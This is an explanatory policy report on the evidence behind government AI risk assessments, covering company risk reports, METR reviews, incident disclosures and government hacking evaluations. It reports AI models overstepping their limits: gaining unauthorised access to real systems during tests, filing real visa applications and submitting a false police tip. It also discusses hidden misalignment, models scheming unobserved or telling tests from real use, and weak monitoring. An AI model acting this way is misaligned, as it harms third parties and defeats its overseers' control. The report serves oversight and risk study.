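# Evidence for government AI risk assessments, including confidential interviews with company insiders

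## What government AI risk assessments are and what evidence they use

A government AI risk assessment is a structured judgement of what could go wrong with advanced AI, how likely it is and how bad it would be. It informs decisions such as whether to write a new law, how much to spend on defending power grids against AI-assisted hackers, or whether an army should buy a particular model. Most assessments concern the work of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Assessors use company disclosures, tests, scientific papers, forecasts, intelligence, and conversations with the companies' current and former staff.

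Governments assess AI risks partly because nobody else has the job. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington security policy think tank CNAS, argues that companies lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage risks to the national interest. A company can measure how well its model answers questions about viruses, but it is much less able to tell which hostile groups already have a laboratory and lack only the know-how.

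The other reason is that defences can take years to build, so a government that waits for proof of a danger may have no defence when the proof arrives. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed. An assessment can't remove the dilemma, but a minister can use it to see how good the evidence is when a decision is due.

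### Why the evidence is hard to get

The evidence is often not very good, because most of what an assessor would like to know is held by a few companies. Bengio and colleagues found that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for and monitor emerging risks, and about how well safeguards work. Officials are therefore short of facts about how models are checked, as well as about the models themselves. A minister may know that a company tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, but not how hard the testers tried. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

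Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model scored on internal tests. They have decent reasons to keep some of this private, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping attackers out. Outsiders can't get the same information by building their own copy, because it would cost too much. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that the cost is growing about 3.5-fold a year, which would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027.

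The gap is widest for models that a company uses but has not released. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model only staff can use does not produce the user complaints, outside research and news coverage that a public product does. Regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or what the company does with them. These systems may be the ones that most need watching, because they are often more capable than anything on sale and companies often run them without the training that makes public versions refuse harmful requests. Companies may also let them change code or launch training runs.

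Kwon and Casper describe the result as circular because oversight requires information that companies would only be forced to disclose under oversight. Their example is a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, which would let regulators demand a company's code, data and model files. To use that power, regulators would already have to know which company to investigate. Nuclear and drug regulators have much less of this problem because American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins.

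*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists four kinds of information that would cover most of what officials need to catch up: what the internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards surround them, and who in the company is in charge of them.

None of this shows that companies are hiding a disaster, but the history of other industries is a reason for caution. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that energy companies did their own climate research and did not fully share the results with policymakers or the public. The comparison is limited because frontier developers do publish some unflattering findings about their own products, but a gap in information can cause harm even when everyone is honest.

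Evidence conflicts on whether AI is now speeding up AI research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests its Mythos models started a new, higher trend in capability. Independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Anthropic may have measured something real that outsiders could not, or it may have chosen tests that favored its models. An official cannot tell which from these two results alone.

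### Who writes the assessments

The term "government risk assessment" covers several quite different kinds of document. The most important differences are who writes them, what information the writers can force others to hand over, and who the intended readers are.

A **commissioned report** is written by an outside body that a government department pays. The body has no legal powers, so it can interview only people who agree to talk, and it reports to the department first. In 2024, for example, the consultancy Gladstone AI published a report on catastrophic AI risks, commissioned by the US State Department and based partly on interviews with company staff.

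An **international scientific review** has no powers either. Researchers summarise published evidence for policymakers in many countries. Bengio and colleagues, for example, do this with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They make no policy recommendations, which probably helps to keep that many governments involved.

**Tests by a government institute** let officials examine a model directly. Britain's institute is the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one is CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which was earlier called the AI Safety Institute and then CAISI. Both largely depend on the developer's cooperation to test unreleased models. CAISSI also published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, which did not require DeepSeek's cooperation because anyone can download the models.

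The audience for such tests can change. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) describes CAISI as a tiny division with no permanent leader that has stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials recently began reporting informally to a White House office. A test written for the White House may be just as good as one written for the public, but outside scientists can't check it for mistakes.

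An **audit** checks an organisation against its own claims or against a standard, and an auditor normally has a right to see the records. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has no such general right over AI companies, so its report *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, relies on covert outside tests of four popular chatbots. Brundage and colleagues want audits more like those accountants do, and propose four levels of assurance. The higher the level, the less an auditor relies on the company's word. The best practice of January 2026 reached only the lowest level. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

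**Intelligence assessments** come from agencies that can collect information secretly, and most of their readers hold security clearances. Some are published, such as the January 2024 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the following two years. Secret collection may be a government's only way to get inside information about foreign developers, which don't have to disclose anything to it.

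A **task-force report** brings together senior officials from several departments, whose main power is that companies and agencies respond to them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026, President Trump's AI task force decided that the White House's science advisers should write one for it on the dangers of AI. The task force answers to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

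These kinds overlap, and an assessment of one kind often draws on assessments of another. It is still useful to know what evidence the assessors could demand. If they could not demand any, a reassuring conclusion may only mean that nobody showed them anything alarming.

### Which evidence answers which question

Most assessments address some mix of five questions, and no kind of evidence is useful for all five. In the table, an *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. An *incident report* is a notice that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or that a safeguard failed. An *insider* is a current or former employee, contractor or leader of a frontier developer with first-hand knowledge of its work.

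| Question | Best evidence | Evidence that cannot answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Evaluations of the model itself, including unreleased versions | Scientific reviews, if the model is unreleased: they rest on published work |
| How securely does the company keep it? | An audit inside the company; intelligence on who is trying to steal the model | Evaluations: a model's answers don't reveal who can copy its files |
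| How does the company make decisions? | Insiders, plus minutes and other internal records | Evaluations, for the same sort of reason |
| What has already gone wrong? | Incident reports and system logs; insiders, for what nobody reported | A new evaluation, which measures present behaviour and not past events |
| What may come next? | Expert forecasts; insiders who know the unreleased models and the plans | Incident reports, which cover only the past |

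Evaluations provide almost no useful evidence for most of the items in the table. Testers might find that a model refuses every request for help with nerve agents, but that result is weak evidence of safety if a thief can copy the model's files and remove the refusals. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about a whole system after examining one part of it. Evaluations are strongest on capability, but even there, Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability.

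Company decisions are even harder to observe from outside. An assessor needs minutes, messages and people's memories to learn whether the company set the launch date before running safety tests, whether anyone objected, and what happened then. Brundage and colleagues therefore say auditors should have governance records and staff interviews as well as access to the model's internals.

There is no very good source for the bottom row. Fist and colleagues cite estimates from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028, and a simple forecasting model from METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, in which over 99% of AI research tasks are automated by 2032. The company leaders know more about the next models, but they also have a reason to impress investors. Four years is a long time in this field, so an assessor who picks one date over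 the other has already decided much of the assessment.

### Three distinctions

**First-hand and second-hand knowledge.** Someone has first-hand knowledge of what they saw, did or measured, and second-hand knowledge of what others told them. The same person can have both. For example, an engineer who ran a security test knows its result first-hand, but may know only from colleagues why the chief executive ignored it.

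The seniority and number of people making a claim are not enough to establish it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fist and colleagues read the letter as resting partly on a claim that the companies are close to fully automating AI research. This is testimonial evidence, meaning what people say, as distinct from documents, data or direct observation. The letter deserves attention because the signatories work where the research happens. But few of them can have seen all of their own company's research, let alone other companies', and the letter gave no specific support for the claim. If many of them formed their view from the same internal presentation, their signatures are much weaker evidence than the same number of separate observations would be.

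**Public and non-public evidence.** Non-public evidence is material that an assessor has seen but that readers of the published report cannot see. It is often better than public evidence because companies leave so much out of what they publish about their work. However, readers have to trust the assessor's interpretation of it. Mistakes are also harder to catch, since only three or four people may be able to check a secret test, compared with potentially thousands for a published one.

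**Volunteered and required evidence.** In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had been unable to load a practice copy of a US government form and had found the real one online. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, and that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The disclosure is useful evidence and to the company's credit. But when disclosure is voluntary, silence from other companies is very weak evidence, because they may have had no incidents, failed to notice them, or chosen not to report them. CNAS expects voluntary sharing to become less adequate as companies have more to lose from openness.

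Legal duties help with this, though perhaps only to a limited extent. SB 53, a California law of 2025, requires large developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Kwon and Casper note that it does not require developers to share the underlying test data or provide a way for anyone independent to check the summaries. Developers therefore still control most of what they tell the state. Some government demands also fall between a request and a law. Hoefer reports that the White House task force said developers "must immediately disclose" incidents, but according to Stan, the task force's first formal meeting discussed no new laws or rules.

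Governments get some evidence that the company neither volunteered nor was required to provide, such as intelligence, the results of covert tests and confidential interviews. In a confidential interview, the assessor may use what the source says but agrees not to name the source. An authorised interview, which the company has approved and usually arranged, counts as volunteered evidence, even if the same engineer gives both interviews.

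## Evidence that AI companies supply

Most assessments start with what companies have already written down. Developers usually publish a system card with each model they release, describing the model's capabilities, test results and known faults. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they assess how dangerous their models are and explain why they consider the risk acceptable. Officials can also send companies questions, and companies report some of their accidents.

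A risk report can provide information that a system card doesn't. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), whose first edition came out in February, covers the whole company, including models that only staff use, and describes safeguards as well as abilities. An official could learn from a system card that Claude Opus 4.6 had extensive knowledge of biology, but would need the risk report to learn what Anthropic was doing to keep that knowledge from terrorists.

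### What the law requires

Companies must now supply some of this material. The table lists the main requirements as of December 2026, and one former US requirement.

| Source of the duty | What the company must provide | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, incident reports, and summaries of the risks from internal use | The public gets the first two; the state's Office of Emergency Services gets the rest | In force since January 2026 |
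| EU AI Act | For the most capable models, technical documentation on request and reports of serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| US executive order of October 2023 | Training plans, security measures and safety test results for the largest models | The Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |

California's SB 53 gives AI companies 15 days to report an incident, counted from the day they discover it, so the deadline may never start for a company that isn't looking for incidents. The definition of an incident is narrow. It mostly covers events that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A company might not have to report that its AI agent broke into a stranger's server if nobody was hurt.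 The law also protects staff who report serious dangers. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour deadline.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 supplies detail that the EU Act lacks. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a full safety report on each of their most capable models, and they report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta declined in 2025, so it had to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The full reports are confidential, so officials in Washington or London can't count on seeing them.

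The US federal government had its own reporting requirement for AI companies for less than 15 months. President Biden created it by executive order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and no general federal requirement has replaced it, although the White House task force plans a reporting system. Congress could weaken the state laws. The blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would override significant parts of them.

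The most informative documents are still largely voluntary. Anthropic publishes its risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules that the company wrote and can change. Anthropic notes in the February report that it addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents, so an assessor who reads only those may miss the best evidence.

When officials question a company, they choose the subject, but the company still chooses the wording of its answer. Mowshowitz relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin about a letter that Anthropic sent to Congress after Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The company wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked this back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it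 could have handled the letter better. An assessor could have relied on such a letter for an account of what happened and treated its explanation of the cause as the company's opinion.

Some officials can compel companies to answer questions. The European Commission can fine an AI company for giving misleading answers. The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to respond, as it did in September 2025 with seven companies whose chatbots act as companions.

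### Reading a risk report

In its February report, Anthropic rated four dangers. It rated sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It rated help with new weapons of those kinds as low, with substantial uncertainty. The fourth danger, which it rated "very low", is automated research and development, meaning that AI does so much of the research in an important field that progress becomes dangerously fast.

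On automated research, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was nowhere near able to do all the work of the company's researchers. Anthropic had tests meant to show this, but the model's scores were nearly too high for the tests to be useful. On one internal set of research tasks, the model reached or approached the maximum score on most. On another, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out the model matching an entry-level researcher, and it scored 0.613. Anthropic also tracked how quickly its models were improving and thought progress had been fairly steady, but it had low confidence in that estimate.

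The remaining evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether the model had a better than even chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher, given up to three months of work on the software and tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it did.

### What a survey of 16 staff can show

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies the survey as the main basis for the rating and finds that it provides little evidence about the overall risk. The most serious problem is that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had privately put the chance at 40%, for example, they would all have chosen that answer, and the company could have reported a unanimous result even though a 40% chance is not very low. Surveying more people with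 the same answer options would not have solved this problem.

The result was not unanimous at first, as five of the 16 people chose a higher answer. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. A more accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one did not say.

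METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it received only summaries of the conversations. The follow-up could still have biased the result toward less risk, because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk. If it had also questioned the other 11, one or two of them might have changed their answers toward more risk. The wording also leaned toward less risk, as one heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

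The small sample is a lesser problem. If 16 randomly chosen employees all said no, about 17% of all staff could still think yes, at the usual 95% confidence level. In the first set of answers, five out of 16 were above the lowest option, so the share of all staff who would answer that way could be anywhere from about 11% to 59%. Both calculations understate the uncertainty because they assume a random sample, whereas Anthropic picked people to get a mix of roles. They also estimate only how many employees hold an opinion, not how likely that opinion is to be right.

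People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Models have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between perceived and actual speed is still a reason to doubt people's own estimates.

Surveys like this are good for collecting reasons. Anthropic's staff reported that the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. An assessor can check claims like these against later models. Staff also estimated how much more productive the model made them. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, so half of them thought their output had at least doubled. Anthropic's rating dealt only with full automation, but METR also objected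 that AI could speed up research dramatically while humans still chose its direction. The productivity estimates are relevant to that objection, though they may be badly off.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in the original report. An official who recorded only that an independent reviewer endorsed the rating would have missed most of what METR found.

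### When nobody has found the problem yet

Months of public use without reported problems are useful evidence only if someone would have noticed the problems. In March, METR reviewed a separate Anthropic report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR wrote that its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without major incidents.

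In January, during a cybersecurity test, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found three such cases in July by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, but missed the January one. Staff discovered it only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

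The January case happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use. But Anthropic didn't know about it when it wrote its February report on Opus 4.6, and neither did METR when it wrote its March review. Both would surely have wanted to discuss it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the period to 15 July. In it, the company rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model acts on motives or reasoning that a fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable.

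According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic changed its risk rating from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Senior people disagreed about the decision. The risk category had also changed, from sabotage in February to misalignment in high-stakes settings in August. Anthropic had become less sure of its own argument, which is arguably more worrying than a measured increase in the risk. It would be wrong to tell a minister that Anthropic had measured such an increase.

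Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through that argument claim by claim. Anthropic divides the risk into known misalignment, hidden misalignment that affects a model in most situations, and hidden misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each it multiplies three things:

risk = chance that the problem exists × harm it would do × share of that harm that safeguards would miss

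Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its inputs. The inputs also depend on each other. Much of the case rests on the claim that the models are bad at scheming unobserved, and Anthropic concedes that several other claims would fail without it.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI company's models are bad at hiding misalignment. There might be a 1% chance of widespread hidden misalignment, with safeguards missing 20% of the harm, so the expected damage would be 0.2% of the worst case. If the models are good at hiding it, those figures might be 10% and 80%, and the expected damage would be 8%, forty times as much. An assessor who thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the models were good at hiding misalignment would estimate about 1% overall, and more than four-fifths of that would come from this possibility. The assessor should therefore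 spend most of the available time checking how well the models can hide misalignment.

Anthropic also asked a Claude model with access to internal messages and documents to review the misalignment section. Claude wrote that the section was largely faithful but that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review was not independent, but its criticisms were specific, and Anthropic accepted them as fair and published them.

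### The missing biological-weapons filters

The most serious disclosure in August concerned Anthropic's filters that block requests for help making biological weapons. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so no reviewer would have seen a dangerous request.

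The February report listed the filters as a safeguard, along with hand-vetting of users whom Anthropic exempted from them. Only outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped even less sophisticated attackers. Anthropic now writes that in February it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. It has since changed its February rating from very low to low.

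Anthropic used another Claude model to search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from exercises in which people tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

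This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on how much the searching model missed. The company could check by planting known dangerous conversations in the data and counting how many the model catches, and an official who receives a search result like this should ask whether it did. Reading a random sample of the unflagged exchanges would be a weaker check, because if staff read 3,000 of them and found nothing, as many as one in 1,000 could still be dangerous, or 133,000 exchanges.

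### What METR's autumn reviews added

METR had some experience of this work by then. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew partly on staff interviews, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed four companies together.

On 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of the new misalignment rating. METR's best guess was that "low" was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It was much less persuaded by safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

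METR's reason for agreeing matters more to a government than the fact that it agreed. If a model is safe because it isn't very capable, a more capable successor may not be safe. By August, Anthropic had an internal model somewhat stronger than the best it had released.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. Those examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who read only the public version would therefore have overrated the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

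METR had much more access for its next assessment, in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can see which one METR chose but can't judge the others.

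### Where company evidence leans

Companies have a commercial interest in a low risk rating, since a high one could delay a product or invite regulation. Anthropic had a further reason to reassure people in October 2026, when it filed to sell its shares to the public. But investors can sue a company that hides serious problems in such a filing, which also gives it a reason to disclose them.

Companies can also bias evidence more subtly by choosing what to measure. Before August, Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons was whether a model could "significantly help" an attacker. It changed this to whether a model could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that, according to Anthropic, its models might give significant help to relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. Those models might well have met the old threshold. The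 new wording may be an improvement, but an assessor should keep a copy of the old threshold and apply both. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and also finds it odd that Anthropic's main categories leave out cyberattacks.

Even a company that wanted to measure everything would struggle to do it well. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

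Lawyers probably make the documents less informative too. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company makes reasonably and in good faith. That should discourage lies, but it may also encourage companies to write less, and more vaguely. Anthropic's February summary uses phrases such as "very low" without percentages, and later events could not easily prove such phrases wrong. An official can ask what range of probabilities the company had in mind.

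### Why assessors need it anyway

Only Anthropic's own staff could have searched 481 million transcripts or worked out that one setting had switched off both the filters and the logging. But a company with good access can still miss things. In April 2026, Anthropic learned only through an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use. It cut off their access within 90 minutes, but the route had been open for several weeks.

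Some company evidence also deserves extra trust because publishing it was against the company's interests. A company has little reason to falsely claim that it left biological-weapons filters off for eleven months. Courts apply similar reasoning to statements against a speaker's interest. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the risk reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming things that it didn't have to.

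An admission like this is good evidence that things were at least as bad as the company describes, but much weaker evidence that nothing worse happened, since a company might admit a moderate problem and keep quiet about a larger one. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. If officials ranked developers by the number of failures they had admitted, Anthropic would probably rank poorly, and other companies would learn to admit less.

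### The false police tip

Late reporting can mislead an assessor even when the report is entirely true. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, the model filled in the form as though it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator.

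CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates Anthropic's notice to 7 October, 81 days after the event. SB 53 would probably not have required Anthropic to report the event sooner, or at all, because nobody was hurt. Haiku 4.5 is also one of the company's smaller models and may not count as a frontier model under the law.

The harm was small, but the delay caused problems. Anthropic's August risk report covered events up to 15 July, three days before the tip, so an official who read it when it came out would have learned nothing about the case. The police could confirm Anthropic's account only because the website had kept its spam. If it had deleted old messages after a month, the company's word would have been the only evidence. Meanwhile, Hoefer's account of the visa applications shows that another Anthropic model was filing forms on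 a real government site between May and August. A prompt report of the first incident might have led someone to stop the rest.

Reporting delays also distort trends. For example, if a company had four incidents every month and reported each one 81 days later, an assessor on 1 October would know about all twelve incidents from April to June but only one or two of the twelve from July to September. The company would seem to have become much safer over the summer, even though its incident rate had not changed.

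Officials can account for reporting delays if companies give three dates with every incident: when it happened, when someone noticed it, and when the company told the government. A long delay before anyone noticed suggests poor monitoring, and a long delay between noticing and telling the government suggests reluctance to report. Officials who know the usual delay can also avoid concluding that recent months had few incidents when some reports have yet to arrive.

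## Tests that governments run themselves

When a company tests its own model, it chooses what to measure, how hard to try and what to publish. Governments run their own tests so that officials can make more of those choices. Officials still need the developer's help for much of the work, and they can make many of the same mistakes as companies.

### A test from start to finish

Testers agree on access with the developer, choose a danger to test for, decide what to compare the model with, run the test and interpret the result. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, is a clear example because AISI published the test's design and its own doubts along with the scores.

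Anthropic gave AISI early access to Mythos Preview, and AISI tested how well it could hack. AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved expert-level puzzles 73% of the time, and no model had solved any before April 2025. But each puzzle tests one skill, whereas a real attacker has to carry out dozens of steps in sequence. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture completely.

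AISI estimated that people would need 20 hours to complete the test. It gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). The model captured the whole network in three attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The best earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. It did not extend that conclusion to well-defended networks, because the test network, The Last Ones, had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. An official who passes this result to a minister should include those conditions, because "AI can now take over company networks" is a much stronger claim.

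Three successes in ten is also a rough figure. At the 95% confidence level, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of the model succeeded in six attempts out of ten a month later. Even if the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time. Better evidence of improvement is that the newer version was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, which it did in three of ten attempts.

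### What to compare the model with

Measuring a task by how long it takes a person gives officials a sense of scale, since anyone can picture 20 hours of skilled work. But AISI warns that AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. A model that can complete a hacking task that takes a person 20 hours may therefore fail at a different kind of task that takes a person 20 minutes. Comparing a new model with earlier ones is a better way to spot change, because testers can give them the same task.

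When assessing weapons risks, ministers mostly want to know how much more an amateur could do with the model than without it. Evaluators call this difference uplift. To measure it, they give some volunteers the AI and others only the internet, set everyone the same harmless substitute for a dangerous task, and compare the results.

Suppose 12 of 30 volunteers finish the task with AI, and 6 of 30 finish it without. The measured uplift is 20 percentage points, but the true figure could be from slightly below zero to about 43 points. Testers would need several times as many people for a firm answer, and the developer might replace the model before the testers finished.

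The methods are still new. CAISSI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its first draft guidance on uplift only on 24 November, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISSI's guidance on simpler, automated tests was also still a draft in early 2026, when NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

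### What better access changes

*Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (CDO Magazine, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have voluntarily agreed to let CAISI test their models before and after release. Outsiders can't easily check the details. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced the agreements on 5 May and removed the information from its website within a week.

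Early access lets testers find problems while the developer still has time to fix them, and lets officials warn the people who would need to defend themselves. But the developer may still be changing the model. Anyone who relied on AISI's April result for Mythos Preview would have underestimated the version AISI tested in May.

Access may also come later than the word "early" suggests. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded, argues that the voluntary testing in a June 2026 executive order leaves a loophole, because only company staff can use the most capable models. A developer could use a model internally for months, then let CAISSI test it a week before launch.

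Testers also learn more from a model without its safeguards. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, they can't tell whether it could. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* says developers will often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions is sensible because thieves can remove safeguards and companies can forget to switch them on, as Anthropic did with its biological-weapons filters. However, an ordinary customer may not be able to get the same help from the public version.

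Classified knowledge matters most for weapons. A university chemist can judge whether an answer is correct, but a government specialist may also know at which step real weapons programmes have failed. Under NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI is to lead unclassified evaluations and work with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies. Testers often can't publish even the questions they asked, because a list of what worries weapons specialists would help someone building a weapon. Readers may get only a one-line conclusion, and few people will have the clearance to check it.

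### A harder network

AISI has since built tougher simulations with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The toughest, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a weakness in it for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models captured the network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model AISI used for comparison, never captured it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault.

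The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The article lists three reasons for caution: AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed every time, the mistake probably can't explain most of the result.

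The missing security team is a bigger problem. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, reports that the model had an average success rate of 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and 51%. The newer model may therefore be better at breaking in without being much better at hiding, which would matter a great deal to a company with a security team watching for intruders.

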